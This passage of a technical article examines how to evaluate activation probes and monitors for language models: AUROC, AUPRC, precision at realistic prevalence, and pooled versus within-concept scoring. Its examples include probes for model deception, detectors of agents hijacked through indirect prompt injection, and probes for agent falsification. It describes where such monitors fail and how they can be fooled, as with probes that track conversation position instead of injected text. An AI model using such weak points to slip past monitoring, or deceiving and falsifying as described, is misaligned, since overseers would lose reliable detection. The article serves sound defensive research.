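But AUROC does depend on the kind of negatives in the test. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on the 10,000 texts, and the researcher adds 90,000 easy negatives that all score below every positive. AUROC rises to 0.995, but a threshold that produced 490 false alarms still produces 490, so precision and F1 don't change. Adding everyday instructions to Fomin's test set would likewise raise his probe's AUROC.

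AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, changes with the class ratio. A probe that guesses at random has an expected AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, which would be 0.02 for the 10,000 texts and 0.5 for a balanced test. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing for a concept with 50% prevalence, but 25 times the chance level for one with 2% prevalence. Averaging AUPRCs over concepts with different prevalence combines scores that have different chance levels.

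Yeats and colleagues divide AUPRC by the prevalence, so that guessing always gives 1. However, the highest possible score still depends on the prevalence. A perfect probe scores 5 when 20% of examples are positive and 50 when 2% are. When they tested probes on all types of tool-calling mistake, most models had an AUROC above 0.80 and a normalised AUPRC above 3.5 at most layers. When they tested on types of mistake left out of training, AUROCs were above 0.75 and many normalised AUPRCs were above 6. These higher normalised AUPRCs probably arose because a test with fewer types of mistake has fewer positives, which raises the highest possible score, and not because the probes were better at detecting unfamiliar mistakes.

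### Thresholds nobody would use

Critics of AUROC mainly object that it ignores prevalence and that it covers parts of the curve that would never matter in practice. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) lists both objections before defending the measure. As an example of the second, a monitor that flagged half of all honest conversations would raise too many false alarms to be useful, but a probe's performance at that threshold still counts towards its AUROC.

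Two hypothetical probes, tested on the same 10,000 texts, show how much this can hide. Probe X ranks 90% of the positives above every negative and places the rest at random among the negatives. Probe Y ranks every positive above 95% of the negatives and below the other 5%.

| | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% | 90% | 0% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 5% | 91% | 100% |
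| AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.16 |

If reviewers can handle about 100 false alarms, probe X catches 180 of the 200 positives and probe Y catches none. If they can handle 490, probe X catches 181 and probe Y catches all 200. AUROC shows neither result.

Real probes show a milder version of this. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam emails from one to ten positives, with either an equal number of negatives or 1,750, and then tested them on text messages. Averaged over the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a false-positive rate of 1% by 0.031. Both differences are small, but a researcher who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the extra negatives helped.

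Tyagi and Heimersheim used test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives so that imbalance would not skew the results. But neither of their measures depends on the class ratio, and discarding negatives to balance a test set makes recall at a low false-positive rate harder to estimate. With 200 negatives, a false-positive rate of 1% is only two texts.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of how to choose training examples when some labels are wrong, omits AUROC because AUROC covers a range of false-positive rates that may not match actual use. It reports recall at fixed false-positive rates, balanced accuracy, and average precision, a common way of calculating AUPRC. For a gamma-ray telescope dataset, it uses false-positive limits of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, taken from the dataset's documentation. According to the same documentation, mistaking background for a signal is worse than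 the reverse.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the charge against AUROC. They write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures how well a model separates the two classes and was never meant to measure the cost of errors. They agree that it is not enough, and that no value of AUROC shows that a model is useful. (They illustrate their argument with an ovarian-cancer model tested on patients of whom 49% had a malignant tumour, so the example itself does not show how AUROC behaves when positives are rare.)

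They also criticise measures limited to part of the curve, because the false-positive rate that people can tolerate depends on prevalence. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate has the same problem. In the example, a rate of 1% gives 98 false alarms alongside 200 positives. If only 0.2% of the texts contained the concept, the same rate would give about 100 false alarms alongside 20 positives. Evaluators therefore have to base the limit on how the probe will be used. A probe meant to show whether a model represents a concept at all may have no such use, and AUROC is then a sensible summary. For a monitor, recall at a false-positive rate that its reviewers could handle is far more informative.

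### Where AUPRC puts the weight

Many researchers respond to rare positives by switching to AUPRC. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better measure for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

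McDermott and colleagues rewrote both measures as averages over the positives' scores. If t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) is the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and flagged(t) is the share of all examples above it, then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of FPR(t) / flagged(t)

The only difference that depends on the probe is the division by flagged(t). Near the top of the ranking, the probe flags few examples, so flagged(t) is small and each false alarm lowers AUPRC a lot. A false alarm further down barely lowers it.

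McDermott and colleagues then considered the smallest improvement to a ranking, swapping a positive with a negative immediately above it. They proved that every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when it happens higher in the ranking. For example, if two of ten texts are positive and they rank second and tenth, AUROC is 0.44, and moving either positive up one place raises it to 0.50. AUPRC, calculated as average precision, starts at 0.35. Moving the upper positive to first place raises it to 0.60, while moving the lower one to ninth raises it to only 0.36.

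Whether that emphasis is right depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do, not just on how rare positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC when misses are the greater danger, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. AUPRC strongly favours probe X over probe Y, which suits reviewers who can read only a few alarms but not a team that must catch every positive.

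Van Calster and colleagues are more critical of AUPRC, arguing that it has no clear interpretation and combines how well the classes are separated with an unstated judgment about how much each type of error matters, because it does not directly count true negatives. For a monitor with a known review budget, reporting recall at the corresponding false-positive rate makes that judgment explicit.

### Concepts that differ in prevalence

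AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking also matters when a test set contains groups with different shares of positives. McDermott and colleagues considered two groups, with the model perfectly calibrated in one of them (among that group's examples with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% are positive). They proved that as the share of positives in that group approaches zero, the probability that the most beneficial swap for AUPRC is entirely within the other group approaches one. A calibrated model gives low scores to nearly everything in a group with hardly any positives, so its mistakes there are far down the ranking, where correcting them adds little to AUPRC.

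To see whether this matters at less extreme values, they simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. At each step they made the change that most improved the chosen metric, either AUROC or AUPRC, over both groups together. Optimising AUROC improved both groups about equally. Optimising AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version, where a change could also make parts of the ranking worse, AUROC in the other group fell. With 100 or 200 examples per group, a prevalence of 1% means only one or two positives, so the simulation is better evidence of how the effect arises than of how large it is likely to be.

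The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence. When prevalence differed more, a high AUPRC was more closely associated than a high AUROC with an advantage for the higher-prevalence group. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the strength of this effect was 0.905.

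The groups could also be concepts in a probe's test set. In the deception sets that Natarajan and colleagues used, if the published breakdown is right, 71% of replies in the convincing game are dishonest, compared with about 2% in the set where the model can lie to prevent harm. The theorem does not affect their AUROCs, which are computed separately for each set. But a researcher who merged the sets and chose a probe by its overall AUPRC might pick one that ranks replies well in the convincing game but is poor at detecting the rare lies told to prevent harm.

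The theorem does not guarantee this outcome, because few probes are perfectly calibrated. A linear probe's raw score is not a probability, and a logistic-regression probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives will usually overestimate the probability of a rare concept. The concept's negatives may then score high enough to be among the mistakes that lower AUPRC most. The theorem is also irrelevant to the running example, because its concepts are balanced. When prevalence differs between concepts, calculating AUPRC separately for each one at least prevents improvements on a common concept from hiding a decline on a rare one.

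## From a balanced test set to a rare behaviour in use

Positives are usually much rarer in deployment than in a monitor's test set. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested probes on activations from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Positives made up 29% of their test set for harassment, 43% for violence, and about half for factual errors and movie-review sentiment. They scored the probes only by AUROC, which isn't enough to work out what share of alarms would be correct if one conversation in a thousand contained harassment. Researchers can estimate that share from a probe's recall and false-positive rate.

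### Precision at any prevalence

Suppose a share p of the cases in use are positive. The probe correctly flags a share p·recall of all cases and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)·false-positive rate. Precision is therefore:

precision at prevalence p = p·recall / (p·recall + (1 − p)·false-positive rate)

The table shows how an activation probe with a recall of 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 1% would classify 100,000 cases.

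| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,700 | 500 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 9,740 | 900 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 1,948 | 980 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 974 | 990 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 97 | 999 | 0.09 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, better recall would hardly help. Among 100,000 inputs, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 999 false alarms even if it detected all 100 positives. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

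The formula applies both rates from the test unchanged, so it assumes that positives have the same distribution of scores in use as in the test, and that negatives do too. Only the proportions of the two classes may differ. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example constructed to meet this assumption. One set has 200 examples, half of them positive, and the other has 10,000, 1% of them positive. Both give the same curve of recall against false-positive rate.

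### Detectors of hijacked agents

An indirect injection can make an AI agent work for the attacker instead of the user. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that look for signs of this in the record of an agent's tool calls. Because these detectors use tool calls rather than activations, their scores are not evidence of how well activation probes work. Only the arithmetic for getting from balanced test results to performance on a rare behaviour also applies to probes.

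Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples in test sets with both classes, and none of the evaluations varied that share. (The audit was not a systematic review, and they say it may have missed relevant work.)

They then tested detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, using 831 attacked sessions and 825 negatives. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data.

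| What the detector reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as number of calls | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Behaviour and sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

On the test set, about 80% of the alarms from the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 are true, but at a prevalence of 2% it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one. The full-text detector does much better, but Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the benchmark was made. Each category of session has its own template, so a detector can succeed by recognising templates.

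### The mix of negatives

The 825 negatives consist of 600 ordinary sessions and 225 hard negatives, which resemble attacks but are harmless. The detector that reads behaviour and tool names flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Its overall false-positive rate is an example-weighted average of the two:

false-positive rate = share ordinary × 11.8% + share hard × 38.7%

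Abbasi and colleagues calculate that precision at 2% prevalence is 0.117 if all negatives are ordinary, 0.076 with the test set's mix, and 0.039 if all are hard. Replacing all the ordinary negatives with hard ones lowers precision as much as a drop in prevalence from 2% to about 0.6% would. Interpreting a precision figure therefore requires knowing the mix of negatives as well as the prevalence.

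The same thing happens with activation probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The hard negatives are legitimate security questions, such as how a well-known data breach worked. The paper compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job. The error rates below are the paper's figures for short prompts, and the precisions are calculated from them using the formula.

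| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| False-positive rate, ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False-positive rate, hard negatives | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Precision at 2%, ordinary negatives only | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Precision at 2%, hard negatives only | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The two classifiers miss the same share of attacks, so which one has higher precision depends only on the mix of negatives. The language model has higher precision if fewer than about 5% of negatives are hard, and the probe does if more are. The share of hard negatives could easily be above that level in a service for security professionals and below it in a general chatbot.

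Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. These weights reflect their own view of the traffic. They want the monitor almost never to flag an ordinary request, but can accept occasional alarms on security questions. Because the paper gives the error rate for each kind of prompt, a team that disagrees with these weights can apply its own.

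Recall depends on the mix of positives in the same way. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence that, like the tool-trace detectors, is not an activation probe. The defence caught 86.20% of malicious records in their original form and 99.88% of those labelled synthetic. It also flagged 19.90% of original benign records and 3.21% of wrapped ones. At 2% prevalence, the overall rates of 94.77% recall and 11.70% false positives give a precision of 0.14, while the rates for original records alone give 0.08.

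### When the test lacks the negatives that matter

Separate error rates help only if the test includes the kinds of negative examples that occur in use. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six open models. The models acted as agents in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, travel, chat and office software. At each step, the probe classified whether the agent had just read text containing an attacker's instructions.

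Standard probes reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on the usual test, in which the negatives are other steps of the attacked tasks. Kale and Vishwanath then built negatives to match each attack. A "clean twin" is the same step of the same task without the attacker's text. A "look-alike" contains a harmless notice formatted like the attack. At the default threshold of 0.5, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes, even in applications the probes had been trained on.

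If all negatives in use were like the clean twins, a probe that flagged 80% of them and caught every attack would have a precision of 0.025 at 2% prevalence. Flagging everything would give 0.020. The formula still holds, but it needs the false-positive rate on the negatives that occur in use, which the usual test doesn't measure.

The standard probes failed because the attacks in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool's output longer. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the usual test in familiar applications without any access to the model. Against clean twins, where position no longer helps, its AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. Adding clean runs and look-alikes to the probes' training data lowered the median share they flagged to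 17% for twins and 11% for look-alikes. The old and new probes had almost the same AUROC on the usual test, so that test could not have revealed the improvement.

Real traffic is unlikely to consist entirely of clean twins, so the 80% is not a forecast for any particular service. A sample of the service's traffic gives a better estimate. When attacks are rare, nearly all of the sample is negative, so the share that a probe flags is close to its false-positive rate. A team can therefore set a threshold without labelled attacks. Kale and Vishwanath set one to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In those applications, the standard probes caught a median of 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probes caught 95%. In new applications the figures were 80% and 82%, so the retrained probes lost most of their advantage on this measure.

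### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

Precision describes a single threshold. AUPRC covers all of them, but its value on a balanced test set applies to a prevalence of 50%. Prevalence-weighted average precision replaces the precision observed in the test set with the one from the formula:

weighted average precision at p = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall) × (precision at prevalence p)

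Suppose half of the positives share a score above every negative, and the other half share a lower score that 10% of the negatives exceed. With the threshold at the higher score, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. With the threshold at the lower score, recall rises to 1, and precision is 0.91 at 50% prevalence but only 0.17 at 2%. Average precision, which weights each precision by the gain in recall, is therefore 0.95 at 50% prevalence and 0.58 at 2%.

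Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed this kind of correction to make precision-based measures comparable between groups or periods with different shares of positives. F1 can be corrected too. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which concerns sparse autoencoders, gives a version for any chosen prevalence:

F1 at p = 2·recall / (2·recall + ((1 − p) / p)·false-positive rate + miss rate)

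For the probe with 97.4% recall at 1% false positives, F1 is 0.98 at 50% prevalence, 0.79 at 2% and 0.16 at 0.1%.

In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a weighted average precision of 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Weighted average precision can also rank detectors differently from AUROC. A language model that judged each of the agent's actions had a higher AUROC than the detector using behaviour alone (0.856 against 0.830), but a lower weighted average precision at 2% (0.089 against 0.152). But at the thresholds set on training data, the language model had the higher precision (0.083 against 0.054). Like AUPRC, weighted average precision emphasises the top of the ranking, so a team planning to catch 80% of attacks would learn more from the precision at its own threshold.

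A researcher could instead discard most of the positives until they make up 2% of the test set. With 825 negatives, this would leave 17 of the 831 attacks, and the result would depend heavily on which 17 remained. Reweighting uses all 831. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues discarded positives, and its uncertainty interval for the AUROC-0.879 detector at 2% prevalence was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so closing that gap with more data would take about six times as many examples.

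Reweighting can't supply missing information about negatives. The full-text detector flagged none of the 825 negatives, which gives it an estimated precision of 1, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At 2% prevalence, Abbasi and colleagues put the lower limit on its precision at 0.771. At 0.1% prevalence, its precision could be as low as roughly 0.15. A team that expects very rare positives needs many more negatives in the test set, even if it has plenty of positives.

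### When nobody knows the prevalence

All these calculations need a value for p, which is often unknown. For example, a developer can hardly know how often a model deceives its users if the monitor is the first serious attempt to find out.

Evaluators can report results for a range of prevalences. Abbasi and colleagues use 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and the size of their test set determines the lowest prevalence they can use. Reporting the prevalence at which half of the alarms would be true also helps. This is about 1% for the probe with 97.4% recall at a 1% false positive rate. A reader who thinks that one conversation in 10,000 contains a lie can then see that most alarms would be false, without agreeing with the evaluators on an exact prevalence.

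Another option is to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which needs no estimate of prevalence. Readers can then put both rates into the formula with their own value of p. Reporting recall at more than one false-positive rate is better, because recall can drop sharply between them. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the positive runs at a 2% false-positive rate but 18.9% at a 1% rate, so halving the false-positive rate eliminated two-thirds of the detections.

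The number of alarms is much easier to predict than the share that will be true. At a prevalence of 2%, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raises 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions. At 0.1% it would raise about 193, because almost all of its alarms are false in either case. A team can therefore work out whether it has enough reviewers before it knows how common attacks are, but it can't tell whether the reviews will be worth the effort.

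### What counts as one case

Recall and the false-positive rate must refer to the same unit before they go into the formula. *AgentDecept* reports recall per run but the false-positive rate per turn. If a harmless run has 20 turns and false alarms occur independently, a rate of 2% per turn means that 33% of harmless runs set off at least one alarm.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this problem central to the evaluation of activation monitors. If a harmless task gives the probe n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability f, then:

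false-positive rate per task = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent, a probe with a 5% false-positive rate per turn will flag 40% of harmless ten-turn tasks and 64% of harmless twenty-turn tasks. If 2% of tasks are harmful, even a monitor that caught all of them would have a precision of about 0.29 with a 5% false-positive rate per task, and about 0.05 with a 40% rate. False alarms are often not independent, as when the same harmless phrase sets off the probe every time. The rate per task could then stay near 5%. A test on single turns can't show where it lies between 5% and the upper limit of n × f, where n is the number of turns and f is the false-positive rate per turn.

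The unit also determines how many negatives a team needs to set a threshold. Suppose a team wants to flag at most 5% of harmless tasks, and sets the threshold at the highest score among m of them. The threshold is too low only if all m scores fall below the level that 5% of harmless tasks exceed, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power m. That probability drops below 5% when m reaches 59. For a 1% limit, m must reach 299. Ten turns from one task do not count as ten independent negatives. In one of Gao's tests, on agents using a web browser, the calibration data had only 23 independent negatives, too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao does not count its false-positive rate of zero as a success.

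Having enough negatives does not guarantee that a threshold will work on new data. Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, treating ten attempts at the same task as one case. This is a stress test of a system that may retry a task, and it does not describe an ordinary single run. One activation probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack at the threshold for 5% false alarms. (Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and labels the test as having insufficient support.)

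Gao used 100 harmless calibration cases to set a threshold for the main activation probe, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. On the test cases, the probe's false-alarm rate was 18.7%, and the rate for a monitor combining activations with text features was 20.0%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the activation probe would do this badly or worse less than 0.2% of the time. The harmless test cases probably had different scores from the calibration cases, although both came from the same benchmark. A team that had planned for 10% would have had almost twice as many false alarms to review.

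## Ranking scores pooled across concepts

AUROC is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. When a test covers several concepts, researchers can calculate AUROC for each concept and average the results, as Natarajan and colleagues did for their ten deception sets. They can instead pool all the examples and calculate a single AUROC, which also compares positives from one concept with negatives from another. These extra comparisons can make a worthless probe look excellent, or make a probe look mediocre even though it perfectly ranks the examples within every concept.

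### Same-concept and cross-concept pairs

AUROC is the number of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting half, divided by the number of pairs. Suppose concept k has pos_k positives and neg_k negatives, and the whole test set has pos positives and neg negatives. Each of the pos × neg pairs either lies in one concept or spans two. The share that lies in one concept is:

λ = (pos₁·neg₁ + pos₂·neg₂ + … + pos_K·neg_K) / (pos·neg)

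Counting the correctly ordered pairs of each kind separately gives:

pooled AUROC = λ·within + (1 − λ)·between

Here "within" is the share of same-concept pairs that the probe orders correctly, and "between" is the same share for cross-concept pairs.

If every concept has the same proportion of positives, λ is the sum of the squares of each concept's share of the examples. In the running example it is 0.80² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.65, so 35% of the comparisons cross concepts. With many small concepts, nearly all comparisons cross concepts. Pooling the 500 similar-sized concepts in AxBench, for example, would give a λ of about 0.002.

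### A score that reads only the concept

Suppose concept P has 90 positives and 10 negatives, and concept Q has 10 positives and 90 negatives. Suppose also that the score is 1 for every example of P and 0 for every example of Q.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 900 | 450 (all ties) |
| Q | Q | 900 | 450 (all ties) |
| P | Q | 8,100 | 8,100 |
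| Q | P | 100 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the AUROC within each concept is 0.50. With λ = 0.18 and a "between" term of 8,100 / 8,200 ≈ 0.988, the formula gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.90.

*Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) divides pairs of loans graded A to G into a similar grid. The model easily ranks a default from grade G above a sound loan from grade A, because grade G loans default more often. It has trouble ranking a default from grade A above a sound loan from grade G.

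Researchers can work out how much a score of this kind could achieve on their own test set before they train a probe. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) proves that the best score that reads only the group ranks the groups by their share of positives. Its AUROC follows from the counts alone:

highest concept-only AUROC = (half of all same-concept pairs + for each two concepts k and l, the larger of pos_k·neg_l and pos_l·neg_k) / (pos·neg)

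Two of the sets used by Natarajan and colleagues are the convincing game, with 397 dishonest replies and 163 honest ones, and the harm-prevention set, with 22 dishonest and 878 honest in the published breakdown. If just these two were pooled, a score that ranked every reply from the game above every reply from the other set would have an AUROC of 0.90, even if it contained no other information about lying. A probe could achieve this by recognising the format of the game.

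In the running example, half of each concept's examples are positive, so the highest concept-only AUROC is 0.50. Balancing the classes within every concept therefore removes this failure, no matter how much the concepts differ in size. The failure can still occur when only the overall totals are balanced, as it does with P and Q, which together have 100 positives and 100 negatives.

Another check is to shuffle the labels within each group and test again. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) did this in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, using eye-tracking data from programmers who read two short programs and answered a question about each. A classifier that used only how widely the readers' gaze was spread told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. It still averaged 0.71 when the labels were shuffled within each program. Most of the wrong answers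 were about one program, whose code had a different shape on the screen.

### Pair counts magnify oversampling

Comparing only same-concept pairs stops a probe from scoring higher by recognising the concept, but it makes the effect of unequal sample sizes worse. In the running example, concept A has 400 positives and 400 negatives, which form 160,000 pairs. Each of the other concepts has 25 of each, which form 625 pairs. A therefore has 16 times as many examples as any other concept but 256 times as many pairs, and it accounts for 98.5% of all same-concept pairs.

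Suppose the AUROC is 0.98 for A and 0.70 for each of the other four.

| Weighting of the five AUROCs | Weight of A | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each concept | 20% | 0.756 |
| By number of examples | 80% | 0.924 |
| By number of pairs | 98.5% | 0.976 |

The "within" term in the decomposition is the pair-weighted mean, 0.976. This mean would still be 0.973 if the probe performed at chance on concepts B to E. A researcher who reports "within-concept AUROC" without naming the weights could mean either 0.976 or 0.756.

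When the classes are unbalanced, the concept with the most examples may not have the most pairs. The harm-prevention set is larger than the convincing game set, but it has so few lies that it yields only 19,316 pairs, compared with 64,711 for the game. Weighting by pairs would give the game more than three times the weight of the harm-prevention set.

Medical researchers can combine results from several hospitals with a random-effects model, a compromise that gives more weight to precise estimates but moves towards equal weights when the hospitals' results really differ. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) uses this model to combine AUROCs calculated separately for each group of patients, leaving out any group with fewer than 30 positive-negative pairs. That minimum is a weak safeguard on its own, since one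 positive and 30 negatives would meet it.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Two studies from 2026 measured both pooled and within-group performance at predicting whether a language model will succeed at a task. Their groups are tasks of differing difficulty rather than concepts, but the arithmetic is the same.

Several published probes predict from a model's early activations whether it will solve a maths problem, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, asked whether such probes detect how an attempt is going or only how hard the problem is. Data with one attempt per problem, as in the closest earlier study, cannot distinguish these possibilities, because every comparison is between different problems and λ is zero.

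Bulut used a public collection of 128 maths problems with 256 attempts at each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. He ran the recorded text back through a compressed copy of the model to obtain the activations, then trained linear probes on them and tested the probes only on problems left out of training. After four tokens of an attempt, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on eight attempts per problem, compared with 0.84 in the earlier study.

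Bulut then tested the same probe on all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems where the model both succeeded and failed often enough to compare. The mean within-problem AUROC was 0.496 when he weighted problems by their number of failures and 0.515 when he weighted them by pairs. Neither differs detectably from guessing, and the same was true at nine later points up to 512 tokens. The upper confidence limits were 0.527 and 0.562, so a small effect remains possible. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by 32 tokens, which Bulut attributes to early activations carrying information about the question that fades as the model writes.

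To test how well difficulty alone could rank attempts, Bulut scored each attempt by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses neither the model's activations nor the attempt's text. It reached 0.981 on the attempts used for the probe's pooled result, 0.873 on about 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, and 0.917 on a set of graduate-level science questions answered by a Llama model. The DeepSeek-R1 result is notable because the score was based on a single other attempt for 92% of the problems.

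(Leaving out the attempt being scored has an odd side effect. If 100 of 256 attempts succeed, a successful attempt gets 99/255 and a failed one gets 100/255, so the score ranks every pair within a problem the wrong way round. Its within-problem AUROC is zero by construction. For a score that gives all attempts at a problem the same value, it is exactly 0.5.)

The activations did contain some information about individual attempts. After seeing the main results, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and at four tokens three of these probes had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they get about 4% of the weight in a mean weighted by failures, compared with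 14% in an equally weighted mean. Weighting by pair counts or failure counts can hide good probe performance on small groups as easily as poor performance.

### Agents that fail

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied tools meant to warn that an AI agent's current run will fail. They start from a real case with the same proportions as P and Q. An agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten, so a predictor that used only the two tasks' failure rates would have a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50.

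Their largest collection has 80,036 runs by three Llama models on 3,591 programming tasks. Only 0.025% of its positive-negative pairs contain two runs of the same model on the same task. The table compares a "difficulty oracle", which uses only how often a model fails at a task, with predictors that use the record of the agent's first few turns. None of these methods uses activations.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
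|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Record of 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Record of 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Record of 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Record of 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The oracle has a much higher pooled AUROC than predictors that use data from the run, although it cannot distinguish failing runs from successful ones at the same task. The other predictors improve as the run goes on, and not only because short runs drop out. In a fixed set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

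They also trained linear probes on activations from two open models, each run ten times on the same 500 tasks. The probes' mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The second model had enough data to rule out a value of about 0.554 or more. For that model, three simple measures of the run's length so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every point tested, but a within-task AUROC of about 0.50. The code repository the agent was working on could be identified almost perfectly from the activations, so the probes had plenty of information about the task to draw on.

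Information about the task is still useful for some decisions. In simulations with a fixed budget of two million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when it chose them by their estimated chance of success, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. But for one of the models, stopping runs early helped only if the within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84, or 0.93 with a smaller budget. The predictors available early in a run had much lower within-task AUROCs.

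These two studies are extreme compared with tests of probes that detect concepts. They have hundreds or thousands of groups with few runs in each, so λ is close to zero, whereas a deception test with five or ten concepts has a much larger λ. But recognising the group is less useful in a deception test, because the share of lies in a deception set mostly reflects how the researchers collected it, and recognising the set doesn't help once the probe is deployed. A hard task will probably still be hard next month, so a predictor that recognises it remains useful.

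Testing within groups can leave most of a result intact. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict patients' sex, age group and race from an image model's representations of tissue slides. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered the AUROCs modestly.

### One threshold for every concept

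Cross-group pairs matter when a probe's scores have to be comparable across concepts. A monitor for lying needs comparable scores because it applies one threshold to every conversation, usually without knowing what kind of lie to expect. Some researchers treat cross-group pairs as a nuisance. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), for example, reports pooled AUROCs only for completeness, on the grounds that within-group ranking is the ability that matters. This is reasonable if users only ever compare examples from the same group.

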